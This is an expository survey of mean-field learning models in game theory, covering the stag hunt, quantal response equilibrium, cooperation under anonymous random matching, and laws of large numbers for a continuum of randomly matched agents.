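# Mean-field learning models of continuum populations playing random pairwise games

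## What is a continuum population playing random pairwise games?

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Many of its models of learning concern large populations, such as drivers on a road network, traders in a market, or animals of one species. Members meet in pairs, play a two-player game, and change how they play as they gain experience. Tracking every member separately soon becomes unmanageable, so theorists often replace the population with a continuum, a population so large that each member has zero weight, much as a single point on a line has zero length. They also assume that members meet partners at random, and they track only averages or distributions across the population.

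Physicists call this simplification a mean-field approximation. It replaces an agent's varied possible partners with their average. In *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review for physicists, Szabó and Fáth describe the standard version as an infinite, homogeneous population with unbiased random matching. They judge that it often gives a good qualitative picture but can fail even qualitatively when agents differ a lot or meet only particular others.

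### Two-player games and the stag hunt

A two-player game lists the strategies open to each player and gives both players a payoff for every combination. A payoff matrix sets out one player's side of this, with a row for each of that player's own strategies and a column for each of the partner's. The running example here is a stag hunt. Each of two hunters goes after either a hare (H), which one hunter can catch alone, or a stag (S), which takes two. The payoffs come from Hu, Soh and Piliouras (2023), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Multi-Population Learning in Network Games*:

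| Own strategy | Partner plays H | Partner plays S |
|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 2 |
| S | 0 | 4 |

H and S are pure strategies. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, such as "S with probability 0.3, otherwise H". Suppose the partner plays S with probability q. Then H earns (1 − q) + 2q = 1 + q on average, and S earns 4q. The advantage of S over H is 3q − 1, which is zero at q = 1/3. If the partner plays S 30% of the time, H earns 1.3 and S earns 1.2, so a payoff-maximising hunter chooses H. At 40%, H earns 1.4 and S earns 1.6, so the hunter chooses S.

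A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The stag hunt has three: both hunters play H, both play S, or both play S with probability 1/3. Both hunters do better at (S, S), where each gets 4, than at (H, H), where each gets 1.

With these payoffs, the stag hunt lacks its usual conflict between the better equilibrium and the safer one, because (S, S) is both. Szabó and Fáth say that one strategy risk-dominates another if it earns more against an opponent who plays every strategy with equal probability. Against such an opponent, S earns 2 and H earns 1.5, so Hu and colleagues are wrong to label (H, H) "risk dominant". H is attractive in this game when fewer than a third of partners hunt stag at the start.

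### Nash's mass-action reading

Mixed strategies are awkward to interpret for a single player, since few people deliberately randomize their actions. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, treated them as probability distributions. In his doctoral thesis of the same year, he also interpreted them in terms of populations, calling this interpretation "mass action". Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, the text of a Nobel seminar, reproduce the passage and note that it appears in no other publication by Nash.

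Nash imagined a separate population of participants for each position in the game. Each play of the game draws one participant at random from each population, and each pure strategy has a stable frequency in its population. Participants in different positions do not collaborate, so the probability of any combination of strategies is the product of their frequencies. Participants don't need to know the whole game or reason deeply about it. They only gather evidence about the payoff of each pure strategy, and once they have learned the payoffs, they use only the strategies with the highest. Every strategy still in use is then a best reply to the frequencies in the other populations, so the frequencies form a Nash equilibrium when read as probabilities.

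In the stag hunt, the mixed equilibrium can describe two populations in which a third of the members always hunt stag and the rest always hunt hare, so no individual randomises. Jörgen Weibull, one of the speakers at the seminar, made the general point that a list of frequencies, one set for each population, is formally identical to a list of mixed strategies.

The population state lists the share of each population that plays each strategy. If members play mixed strategies, it lists the average mixed strategy in each population instead.

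Nash's argument takes stable frequencies as given and does not show that learning would produce them. In the stag hunt, the mixed state with shares at one third is unstable, because a slight excess of stag hunters makes S the better choice and rewards further switching. A state in which the shares have stopped changing is also not always a Nash equilibrium. Weibull considered agents who only copy strategies already in use around them. If they all start with the same strategy, they keep it even when an unused strategy would pay more. Small disturbances, such as a few members trying the better strategy, move the population away from that state. Weibull showed that every dynamically stable state is a Nash equilibrium if, whenever some strategies pay above the population's average, at least one of them has a positive growth rate. Whether a population reaches a Nash equilibrium depends on how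 its members learn, which Nash's thesis left open. Biologists later arrived at the population view independently, and it came naturally to them because animals inherit strategies rather than deliberate over them.

### The population network game

A population network game extends this picture to many populations, some of which interact and some of which do not. In the definition that Hu and colleagues use, the game has these parts:

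- a graph whose vertices are populations, each of them a continuum of agents;
- for each population i, a finite set Sᵢ of pure strategies;
- for each edge between populations i and j, two payoff matrices: Aᵢⱼ for members of i playing against members of j, and Aⱼᵢ for members of j playing against members of i.

No edge joins a population to itself. In each time step, every member of population i plays a two-player game with one randomly drawn member of each neighbouring population. The agent chooses one strategy, pure or mixed, for all of these games. The stag hunt is the smallest case, with two populations, one edge, and the same payoff matrix for both populations.

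Write xᵢ for the column of probabilities with which an agent of population i plays its strategies, and xⱼ for the average play of population j. The agent's expected payoff is

rᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢᵀ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ,

where the sum runs over the neighbours j of population i, and the superscript T turns the column xᵢ into a row. Each term multiplies every entry of the payoff matrix by the chance that this pair of strategies meets, and adds up the results.

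Requiring agents to use the same strategy against all neighbours matters most when different neighbours reward different choices. Hu and colleagues study a line of five populations playing a version of matching pennies, in which each agent chooses heads or tails. Population 1 always plays heads and population 5 always plays tails. Agents in populations 2, 3 and 4 gain 1 if they match their partner from the next population and lose 1 if they don't. Against the previous population, they lose 1 for matching and gain 1 for not matching. In equilibrium, populations 2 and 4 both play tails, so an agent in population 3 gains from one partner exactly what it loses to the other, whichever side it picks. Any mix of heads and tails in population 3 is therefore consistent with equilibrium, and the game has infinitely many Nash equilibria.

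*Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* (2022) describes an ordinary network game in which each vertex is one agent, who plays a single strategy against the same neighbours every time. In a population network game, each vertex is a population, and an agent's partners change from round to round but always come from the same neighbouring populations. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* that the two games coincide when all members of each population play alike.

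### Why only the average matters

Take an agent with mixed strategy x who may meet any of n partners with equal chance, where partner k plays the mixed strategy yₖ. Against partner k the expected payoff is xᵀAyₖ. Averaging over partners gives

(1/n) Σₖ xᵀAyₖ = xᵀA × (1/n) Σₖ yₖ = xᵀAȳ,

where ȳ is the partners' average play. The middle step is just the distributive law, since x and A are the same whichever partner turns up. Hu, Hu and colleagues write the payoff in this way, first as an average over individual partners and then in terms of the mean.

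An agent playing the stag hunt has the same expected payoffs whether half the population always plays S and half always plays H, or everyone plays S half the time. In both cases H earns 1.5 and S earns 2. This equivalence assumes that every partner is equally likely and that a partner's play is independent of the agent's own. The second assumption takes some care to state rigorously for a continuum.

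Random pairwise matching makes payoffs linear in the population state. For a single population that plays against itself, Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, writes the payoffs as F(x) = Ax, where F(x) lists the payoff to each strategy in state x. More general population games can have nonlinear payoffs. *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026) allows populations of different sizes and any continuous payoff function of the state, which could cover a road that slows down sharply once enough drivers use it.

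Only the expected payoff is linear here. A stag hunter who meets one partner earns either 0 or 4, not the expected 1.2. An agent who learns from a few such meetings sees a noisy version of the average, and if its choices respond nonlinearly to payoffs, the noise need not cancel out.

### Logit response and quantal response equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium requires every agent to pick the best strategy however slim its lead. With 30% of partners playing S, the lead of H is only 0.1, yet a population of exact maximisers would play H down to the last member. Most of the learning models in this literature use a softer rule, the logit response, which plays strategy s with probability

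exp(β uₛ) / Σₛ′ exp(β uₛ′),

where uₛ is the expected payoff of s and the sum in the denominator runs over all the agent's strategies. The parameter β ≥ 0 sets how sharply choices react to payoffs. At β = 0 the agent picks at random with equal probabilities, and as β grows the response approaches a best reply. In the stag hunt with 30% of partners on S, the logit response plays S with probability 0.475 at β = 1, 0.378 at β = 5, and less than 0.01 at β = 50. Notation varies: Osawa works with a noise level η, which is 1/β, and Hu and colleagues call β itself a temperature, although in physics a high temperature means more noise.

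*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) builds an equilibrium concept on noisy choice of this kind. Players respond to relative expected payoffs with some error and assume that others do the same. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a fixed point of this process. In a population network game with logit responses, a QRE is a state in which each population's average play is the logit response to its neighbours' average play.

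At least one such state always exists. The logit response is a continuous map from the set of population states into itself, and that set is closed, bounded and convex, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem applies. There may be several. In the stag hunt a QRE requires both populations to play S with the same probability q, where

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(3q − 1))).

At β = 1 the only solution is q ≈ 0.80. At β = 5 there are three solutions, one below 0.01, one near 0.27 and one above 0.9999. They correspond to the three Nash equilibria, though the middle solution is somewhat below the equilibrium value of 1/3. The number of solutions changes from one to three at β ≈ 3.1, so whether this population faces an equilibrium selection problem depends on how noisy its members' choices are.

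Multiple solutions make the concept harder to fit to data. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) handles this in two-player games by following a single connected branch of solutions as β changes. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that the logit version selects one Nash equilibrium in generic games as the error goes to zero. In the stag hunt, the share playing S along the branch starts at one half when β = 0, reaches 0.80 at β = 1, and approaches 1 as β increases further.

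In a zero-sum network game, where the payoffs of all players always add up to zero, the QRE is unique for any finite β. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) proves this by supposing that there are two equilibria, p and q. The logit formula relates the difference between the logarithms of p and q to the difference between the payoffs in the two states. Weighting this by the difference between p and q and summing over players gives an equation with a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences on one side. These measure how far apart two distributions are and are zero only if the distributions are equal. On the other side, the payoffs cancel because the game is zero-sum. The divergences are therefore zero, so p and q are the same state. The five-population line has infinitely many Nash equilibria but only one QRE, in which population 3 plays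 heads half the time.

Osawa recalls that a logit QRE is also an exact Nash equilibrium of a modified game. The modified game adds −(1/β) log xₛ to the payoff of each strategy s, where xₛ is the share of the population playing s. This term is large for rare strategies, so every strategy has a positive share in a QRE.

The size of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by ten reduces the fitted β to a tenth, as *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes about estimates for language models. Papers on population network games use different payoff formulas, so their values of β may not be comparable. Hu and colleagues sum over neighbours in the 2023 paper, while Hu, Hu and colleagues divide the sum by the number of neighbours. This choice changes the quantal response equilibria but not the Nash equilibria. For a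 population with four neighbours, averaging has the same effect as dividing β by four. If all populations have the same number of neighbours, a single change of β converts one convention into the other. This conversion fails on a star-shaped network, because averaging makes the hub noisier but leaves the outer populations unchanged.

### Labelled agents, finite states and the continuum

The same symbols often stand for three different mathematical objects. In a population of N = 10 stag hunters, the fullest description records what each labeled agent plays, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities for pure strategies alone, and more if it also records each agent's beliefs. The finite population state drops the labels and keeps only the number of agents playing S, from 0 to 10. Under random matching, that count is enough to calculate a partner's expected payoff. The continuum state is the share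 of agents playing S, which can be any number between 0 and 1.

Both papers on population network games call each vertex a continuum but define its average play as a sum over agents divided by their number, which is the formula for a finite population. This is harmless for expected payoffs but can matter elsewhere. In a population of ten, the share of stag hunters cannot equal the threshold of one third exactly. The neighbouring population does better with H when there are three stag hunters and with S when there are four, so a single agent switching from H to S can change the best reply of everyone in the neighbouring population, which no individual in a continuum can do.

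If ten agents each play S with probability 0.3, exactly three of them hunt stag in only about 27% of rounds, whereas a population of three agents who always hunt stag and seven who always hunt hare produces three stag hunters every time. In a continuum, a suitable law of large numbers makes the share playing S 30% in every round, whether all agents play S with probability 0.3 or 30% of them always play S and the rest never do.

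## Why replace individual agents with a continuum?

Consider a population of 100 agents with three strategies each. The labelled description records what every agent plays and has 3¹⁰⁰ possible values, about 5 × 10⁴⁷. The finite population state records only how many agents play each strategy, so it has 102 × 101 / 2 = 5,151 possible values. The continuum state needs two numbers, the shares of two of the strategies, because the third share is whatever remains.

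Modellers also use a continuum because independent noise in individual choices averages out in a large population, and because an agent too small to affect anyone else's future play has little reason to look ahead. Each reason for using a continuum depends on its own assumptions, and the last reason is the least secure.

### Fewer numbers to track

Agents' labels can be dropped only if the agents are anonymous, meaning that swapping the labels of two agents makes no difference to anyone else. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (Hu, Leung et al., 2020) treats anonymity as one of three basic properties of a population game, along with having many agents and each agent having little or no effect on any other. The saving from using a continuum grows with the number of strategies. With ten strategies, 100 agents can be distributed in about 4.3 trillion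 ways, while nine numbers describe a continuum, however many agents it represents.

Elokda, Censi and Bolognani (2021), in *Dynamic population games*, make the same case for games in which each agent also has a changing private state, such as a bird's hunger. The classical tool for these is the stochastic game, which tracks every player's state, but practical versions rarely include more than a few agents. It is also implausible that an agent in a large population knows the identity and state of all the others.

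Counting how many agents play each strategy isn't enough to describe a population of learning agents, because each agent has its own beliefs or reward estimates. Hu, Leung and colleagues begin with one differential equation per agent. The equations are coupled, since agents affect each other's rewards, and the system becomes intractable as the population grows. They replace it with a single equation for the density of agents at each possible value of the estimates. This leaves only one equation to analyse, although the density is infinite-dimensional. The replacement also requires a stronger kind of anonymity, in which all agents use the same learning rule with the same settings, and agents with the same estimates receive the same reward.

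### Individual noise averages out

Suppose each of N agents in the stag hunt independently plays S with probability 0.3. The share playing S then has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / N), which is about 0.046 for 100 agents and 0.0046 for 10,000. S is the better reply when this share exceeds one third, which happens in about 22% of rounds with 100 agents, about 1% with 1,000, and fewer than one in a trillion with 10,000. Szabó and Fáth observe that such microscopic fluctuations usually average out, so the population as a whole behaves smoothly.

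Independence matters more than the number of agents. If the choices of any two agents have a correlation of 0.01, perhaps because all of them hear the same news, the standard deviation never falls below 0.046, however many agents there are. The average over a million such agents fluctuates about as much as the average over 100 independent ones. A shock common to everyone must therefore appear in the population equation. When choices are independent, the continuum model treats the averaging as exact, which requires a law of large numbers for a continuum of agents.

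### Agents too small to influence others

Learning models usually assume that agents are myopic, meaning that agents respond to what they believe others are doing now and ignore how their own actions might change what others do later.

Between two fixed partners, this mistake can substantially lower a player's payoff. For example, a hunter's partner might predict behaviour from past frequencies, starting with the equivalent of two stag and eight hare observations. The partner expects stag only 20% of the time, so hunts hare. A hunter who plays stag anyway earns 0 instead of 1 for three rounds, after which the partner has seen stag in 5 of 13 observations and switches. From then on the hunter earns 4 instead of 1, so the fourth round makes up the whole loss.

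Teaching partners this way doesn't work in a population of a million randomly matched hunters. A hunter who plays S for three rounds meets three different partners. Each partner then has 3 stag observations out of 11, still too few to switch, and the hunter will probably never meet any of them again.

This defence of myopia assumes that a small action has small consequences. That holds when agents average many observations, but it can fail when they react sharply to a single event.

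### How one defection spreads through a finite population

The standard counterexample uses the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs below follow Pei (2023), *Lecture 16*, where g > 0 is the gain from defecting on a cooperator and l > 0 is the loss to a cooperator who meets a defector.

| Own action | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −l |
| Defect | 1 + g | 0 |

Defection gives a higher payoff in a single round whatever the partner does, so a myopic player always defects. Suppose N players form new random pairs every round. They do not know whom they are meeting, and they see only what happens in their own matches. Each player multiplies the next round's payoff by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, which is higher for more patient players.

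Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that such a community can sustain cooperation even though each member knows only personal experience. Everyone cooperates until they see a defection in one of their own matches, and then defects in every later round. The threat works as follows:

1. While nobody defects, every player earns 1 per round.
2. One player defects and gains g. The partner sees this and will defect from the next round on.
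3. In the next round, the two of them usually meet two new people, who also switch. The number of defectors goes from 1 to 2 to 4 and keeps roughly doubling while most of the population still cooperates.
4. Eventually almost everyone defects. The original defector now earns 0 per round where continued cooperation would have paid 1.

If δ is high enough, a defector's later loss outweighs the early gain, and universal cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. Let g = 1. Two players who always meet each other need δ of at least 0.5, and four randomly matched players need about 0.69. In a large population, the share still cooperating after t rounds is roughly exp(−2ᵗ/N), so in a population of a million, half have switched after about 19 rounds and nearly all after 22. Cooperation in a population that size requires δ of about 0.97. A permanent defector averages 1.74 per round in discounted terms at δ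 = 0.9, compared with 1 for cooperators, but only 0.36 at δ = 0.99.

Players must also be willing to carry out the punishment. Someone who sees a defection in the first round will conclude that almost everybody else is still cooperating. A patient player may then prefer to keep cooperating, since this slows the spread of defection. Kandori addressed this by making l large enough that cooperating with a defector hurts too much, but Pei points out that the required l becomes implausible in large populations.

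Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, softened the punishment instead. After each round, a public random draw may trigger an amnesty, which returns everyone to cooperation. Ellison set the chance of amnesty so that a player who has seen no defection is exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Once other players have started to defect, one more defector does less damage, since some of the players they convert would have switched anyway. A player who has seen a defection therefore prefers to defect. This works for any g, l and N if players are patient enough. Ellison then removed the public draw by dividing the rounds into several interleaved games, so that a defection in one has no effect on the others.

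Later work went well beyond the prisoner's dilemma. *Enforcing social norms* (Deb and González-Díaz, 2019) shows that anonymous buyers and sellers can sustain honest trade by starting with a phase in which one side builds trust. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) surveys these results, including a folk theorem for anonymous random matching that Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky proved in 2020. A folk theorem says that sufficiently patient players can reach essentially any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than they could secure against hostile opponents. For a fixed N, random matching and anonymity therefore don't force players to be myopic.

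### Why the threat disappears in a continuum

In a continuum, one defection still produces at most 2ᵗ defectors after t rounds. Any finite group has zero weight in the population, so the original defector has zero probability of ever meeting another defector. The original defector therefore earns 1 + g in every round, and no δ below 1 makes cooperation worthwhile.

Wolitzky attributes the conflict between the finite and continuum results to the order of limits. Cooperation survives as δ rises towards 1 with N fixed, but fails as N grows with δ fixed, because the punishment then arrives too late. When both change together, the punishment is strong enough if (1 − δ) log N tends to zero, which is a mild condition because the logarithm grows slowly. In the example with g = 1 and δ = 0.99, the population would need more than 10²⁰ members before the threat failed. Population size alone is therefore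 a poor reason to treat patient agents as negligible.

Having zero weight in the population does not always remove a person's incentive to look ahead. Suppose each person carries a record that partners can see, as sellers do on eBay. A record is good if every past match ended in mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Two people with good records cooperate, and all other pairs defect. Someone who cheats a cooperator gains g once and earns 0 ever after, so with g = 1 cooperation needs only δ ≥ 0.5, even in a continuum. Cheating does not change the population state, but it makes all future partners defect against the cheater. *Steady-State Equilibria in Anonymous Repeated Games, II* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) studies the harder case in which records show only a person's own past actions and not what the partners did. Lasting partnerships can also restore cooperation. A myopic learning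 model with random matching implicitly excludes both ways of sustaining cooperation.

### Noise makes agents negligible

Equilibria with finitely many agents can differ radically from those with a continuum, which Levine and Pesendorfer (1995) called a paradox in *When Are Agents Negligible?*. They found that the paradox disappears if players observe each other's actions with noise and the total noise does not vanish too quickly as the population grows.

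*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) shows how noise matters with an example in which a public signal after each round indicates whether everyone cooperated or at least one player defected. If players make no mistakes, the signal reveals a single defection in a population of any size, and the patience that cooperation requires doesn't depend on the number of players. But if each of 1,000 players defects by accident 1% of the time, the chance that nobody does so in a given round is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The signal then indicates a defection in almost every round, whatever any one player does, so players can no longer use it to deter defection.

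Earlier theorems establish this more generally. Wolitzky's survey credits Green in 1980 and Sabourian in 1990 with showing that play becomes approximately myopic as N grows and δ stays fixed. Both assumed directly that one player's action has only a small effect on what others observe. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky, in *Large Non-Anonymous Repeated Games*, extended Sabourian's result to non-anonymous games, in which it matters who took which action. Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer (1998), in *When are nonanonymous players negligible?*, also dropped anonymity, for games between one large player and many small ones.

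In later models, the small effect comes from independent noise. If each player's action leads to one of two outcomes, and noise gives both outcomes some minimum probability, the average chance that a player decides a yes-or-no signal is at most of order 1/√N. The most a player can gain or lose in the future is of order 1/(1 − δ). The incentive to look ahead is at most the product of the two, so a hundredfold increase in population lowers this bound about tenfold. Sugaya and Wolitzky sharpen the result by measuring the signal's information in bits per round, written C. Play is approximately myopic when (1 − δ)N/C is large. At a fixed δ, the information needed to sustain cooperation therefore grows in proportion to the population.

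These results don't fully answer Kandori's example. In random matching, every player sees a partner's action, so the total information grows with N, although it is scattered among the players. Ellison's modified strategies also survive rare independent mistakes when N is fixed. But Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved that if each player has a small independent chance of being a type who always defects, cooperation becomes impossible in a large anonymous population, however patient the players are.

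In the proof, other players cannot distinguish a normal player who decides to defect forever from one more player of the bad type. With 10,000 players, each with a 1% chance of being bad, 100 and 101 bad types are almost equally likely, so the extra defector barely changes the behaviour the population should expect. Permanent defection therefore brings almost no additional punishment. Since it also earns more in each match, normal players must already be defecting nearly all the time.

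*Meanfield approximation of forward-looking population dynamics* (Iijima and Oyama, 2025) has the closest result for learning models. In its model, agents leave at random times, and each newcomer chooses an action for life after seeing a signal of the population state. In a public-goods version, contributing is costly, and an agent with no influence on others would never do it. But if newcomers see the state perfectly and the cost is low enough, there is an equilibrium, however large the population, in which they contribute as long as everyone else currently does. If the signal is noisy and its distribution changes smoothly with the state, this equilibrium disappears in large populations. Each agent's choice is then nearly optimal under the slightly false belief that it has no influence on others.

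This supports the usual practice in learning models better than pointing to the population's size. Logit agents choose every strategy with positive probability, so their own choices add independent noise, provided β stays fixed as N grows. The case is weaker for agents who rarely make mistakes and react strongly to single events.

### From a continuum equilibrium to N players

A Nash equilibrium of the continuum game is usually only an approximate equilibrium for N players. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching alone. Suppose that payoffs depend smoothly on the population state, so that a small change in the state causes at most a proportional change in payoffs. Starting from a continuum equilibrium x, the argument runs:

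1. Assign whole numbers of agents to the strategies so that each share is within 1/N of its value in x.
2. Every payoff is then within a constant multiple of 1/N of its value at x.
3. When one agent switches, the shares move by a further 1/N, with an effect of the same order.
4. At x, every strategy in use already had the highest payoff. The gain from switching is therefore at most a constant multiple of 1/N.

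In the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt, a third of each population plays S, which a population of 10 agents can't match exactly. The nearest state has three stag hunters in each population, and a stag hunter gains 0.1 by switching to H. The gain falls to 0.01 with 100 agents per population and 0.001 with 1,000. If every agent instead plays S with probability 1/3, the equilibrium is exact for any population size N, because expected payoffs in pairwise games depend only on average play. When payoffs are nonlinear in the state, random fluctuations in the shares can add an error of order 1/√N.

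These bounds cover only the immediate gain from switching. In repeated play, the finite game may also have equilibria with no counterpart in the continuum. In the randomly matched prisoner's dilemma, for example, universal cooperation is an equilibrium only in the finite version, while universal defection is an equilibrium in both. Iijima and Oyama rule out such extra equilibria in their model by assuming noisy observation and a further condition on the signals. The equilibria of the large finite game and the continuum game then approximate each other, up to small gains from deviating. Separate error bounds describe how closely a finite population follows a learning equation over time.

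### Learning models and mean-field games

The term "mean-field game" normally refers to models with a different kind of agent, one that plans optimally. Huang and colleagues, and independently Lasry and Lions, introduced these games. Elokda and colleagues summarise the equilibrium condition as follows. Each agent solves a control problem that takes the whole population's behaviour as given, and the resulting plans must together reproduce that behaviour. One can find an equilibrium by guessing the population's future path, working backwards to each agent's best plan, running the population forwards under those plans, and adjusting the guess until the two paths agree.

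A learning model only runs forwards in time, because agents respond to past observations or current payoffs. Hu, Leung and colleagues avoid the term "mean-field game" because agents in such games typically don't learn. Research that adds learning to these games is mostly about whether play eventually reaches equilibrium, whereas they study the process of adjustment. In the intermediate approach of Elokda and colleagues, agents care about future rewards but evaluate them as if the current distribution of the population will persist, so they don't have to predict its path.

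Myopic and planning models can make opposite predictions from the same starting point. Suppose members of one large population play the stag hunt with each other, and 30% initially hunt stag (S) while the rest hunt hare (H). S is the better reply only when more than a third of the population plays it. Agents leave at random at rate 1, and each replacement picks a strategy for life. Myopic newcomers choose H, so stag hunting dies out. If newcomers instead look ahead and expect all later arrivals to choose S, they expect the share of stag hunters to be 1 − 0.7e⁻ᵗ, which passes one third after about a twentieth of an average lifetime. Unless they discount the future extremely heavily, they do better with S, and their expectation comes true. An expectation that everyone will choose H is also self-fulfilling, so the planning model has at least two equilibrium paths, while the myopic model has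 one.

Iijima and Oyama show that a little observation noise can determine which path patient agents take. In two-action coordination games of this type, as the population becomes large and the noise then becomes small, only one equilibrium remains, in which everyone chooses the risk-dominant action. In this stag hunt that action is S, so patient planners end up hunting stag from the same 30% start that leads myopic learners to hunt hare.

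## Can a continuum of agents be matched in independent random pairs?

If 30% of a continuum population hunts stag and partners meet at random, the model assumes that exactly 30% of the stag hunters meet another stag hunter in every round. The usual justification is a passing reference to the law of large numbers. But the classical law applies to a sequence of independent draws, where the average of the first n draws approaches the mean as n grows. A continuum has no first n members, so theorists have to define the share as the size of a set of agents and then prove that it has the expected value. Pairing also complicates the proof, because if one agent meets another, the second must meet the first, so the meetings cannot all be independent in any obvious sense.

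A continuum of agents can form independent random pairs, but only if the model uses a measure of group size other than ordinary length.

### Why the law of large numbers is not enough

Let each agent be a point between 0 and 1, and let a group's share of the population be its total length. Intervals have a length, and so do the sets built from them in countably many steps, which are called measurable. Other sets are too irregular to have a length. When agents choose independently, an agent's choice doesn't depend on those of its neighbours on the line, so the set of stag hunters may not be measurable.

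Judd (1985), in *The law of large numbers with a continuum of i.i.d. random variables*, identified two problems. First, the share of agents playing S may be undefined, because the set of stag hunters may not have a well-defined length. Judd showed that a suitable choice of probability measure gives such outcomes probability zero without changing the probabilities for any finite group of agents. Second, even with such a measure, the share may differ from its expected value.

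The reason is that independence and the probability 0.3 only determine the probabilities of events that involve countably many agents. A countable group has zero length, so its members' choices don't affect the share. In one consistent model, every agent independently plays S with probability 0.3, yet at most countably many agents play S in any outcome, so the share of stag hunters is always zero. Duffie and Sun (2011), in *The Exact Law of Large Numbers for Independent Random Matching*, point out that similar constructions can reproduce any pattern of behaviour chosen in advance.

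Feldman and Gilles (1985), in *An expository note on individual risk without aggregate uncertainty*, found that the law cannot hold at once for every group in certain countable families, such as the intervals with rational endpoints. Suppose that 30% of the agents in each of these intervals play S. Every measurable group can be approximated by a collection of such intervals, so 30% of every measurable group must play S. This is a contradiction, because the stag hunters are a measurable group and all of them play S.

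*The Monte Carlo Integral of a Continuum of Independent Random Variables* (Hammond, 2023) makes the stronger claim that the pattern of choices is almost surely non-measurable. The argument starts from the fact that any fixed group of positive length has zero probability of containing only stag hunters. But the set of stag hunters changes between realisations, and there are uncountably many possible groups, so these zero probabilities do not rule out a measurable set of stag hunters. Judd's construction is a counterexample to the general claim, so the share of stag hunters is not necessarily undefined.

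### What a random matching should satisfy

Podczeck and Puzzello (2010), in *Independent Random Matching*, set out the properties that economists usually want. In plain words, the main ones are:

- **One mutual partner.** Every agent has exactly one partner, who is somebody else, and each is the other's partner.
- **Preserved shares.** Any group has the same share of the population as the group of its partners.
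- **Proportional chances.** An agent's probability of meeting a member of some group equals that group's share.
- **Mixing.** With probability one, the fraction of group A that meets members of group B equals B's share of the population.
- **Independence.** Knowing whom one agent meets gives no information about whom another agent meets.

When agents are paired off in a finite population, any group makes up the same share of the population as its partners do together. This can fail in an infinite population, where a group with an eighth of the agents can pair off one-to-one with a group five times its size.

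A matching can give every agent the right chance of meeting each type without mixing the types in those proportions. Podczeck and Puzzello divide a population into eight equal groups and choose one of four pairings of the groups with equal probability. Suppose the first four groups hunt stag and the rest hunt hare. Half of the stag hunters meet hare hunters under two of the pairings, none do under a third, and all do under the fourth. Every agent therefore has a 50% chance of meeting a stag hunter, which equals the stag hunters' share of the population. But with the stag-hunt payoffs used earlier, the stag hunters' average payoff is 2 under the first two pairings, 4 under the third and 0 under the fourth. Each agent's expected payoff is correct, but the population faces random shocks, so a deterministic equation would not describe its learning.

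Mutual partnership does not conflict with independence in a continuum. Any two given agents meet with probability zero, so the fact that a meeting would involve both of them does not affect the probabilities.

### Matchings with the right proportions

Boylan (1992), in *Laws of Large Numbers for Dynamical Systems with Randomly Matched Individuals*, replaced the continuum with an infinite sequence of agents and defined a group's share as the limit of its frequency among the first n agents. Boylan constructed a matching scheme under which the random and deterministic systems coincide. Duffie and Sun say it is unclear whether this scheme satisfies their independence condition.

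If every agent in a countable population has zero weight, ordinary measure theory gives the whole population zero weight too, because the population's weight must equal the sum of its agents' weights. Feldman and Gilles noted that independence and the law of large numbers are compatible if weights only have to add up over finitely many groups. Gilboa and Matsui used a measure of this kind in a matching model with two countable populations, but many standard theorems about limits and averages fail under such measures.

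Alós-Ferrer (1999), in *Dynamical systems with a continuum of randomly matched agents*, returned to the continuum and showed that matchings with the required proportions exist. The method randomly rearranges pieces of the unit interval while preserving their lengths. Duffie and Sun object that the resulting matches are not independent across agents. The construction also depends on which agents have which type (a type can be a strategy). This is awkward for learning models because agents change strategy after each round, so the modeller must then build a new matching.

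On the unit interval with ordinary length, no single matching works for every assignment of strategies. Podczeck and Puzzello give a short proof. Let B be any half of the population, and let A be the set of B's partners in the matching. Every member of A meets a member of B, although mixing requires only half of them to do so. Mixing need not hold for a group like A, which is chosen after the matching is known. But with ordinary length, if mixing holds for the countably many intervals with rational endpoints, it holds for every measurable group, including A. A matching that works for all assignments therefore needs a different measure of group size.

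### The exact law of large numbers

Sun found a way to avoid the measurability problem in 1998 and generalised it in 2006. Imagine a table with one row for each agent and one column for each state of the world, where a state determines the outcome of every random draw. Each cell contains the strategy that the agent plays in that state. A row describes one agent's probabilities, and a column describes the population in one realisation. The aim is to get the same answer whether we average along the rows or down the columns first.

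Fubini's theorem guarantees this for tables that are measurable in the ordinary product of the two spaces. A finite number of rectangular blocks, each combining a group of agents with a set of states, can approximate such a table. Agents in the same block then behave almost identically, so independent choices can form such a table only if almost every agent's choice is certain.

A Fubini extension is a probability measure on the table that extends the ordinary product measure to more sets of cells. It still satisfies the conclusion of Fubini's theorem for every integrable function, so both orders of averaging agree.

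Duffie and Sun state Sun's exact law of large numbers in this setting. In terms of strategies, it is:

*Suppose that the table of strategies is measurable in a Fubini extension and that almost every agent's strategy is independent of almost every other agent's. Then, with probability one, the distribution of strategies in the population equals the average of the agents' individual probability distributions. The same holds within any fixed group that has a positive share of the population.*

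"Almost every" allows exceptions whose total share is zero. The word "fixed" removes the earlier paradox about the stag hunters, because we can identify that group only after the draws.

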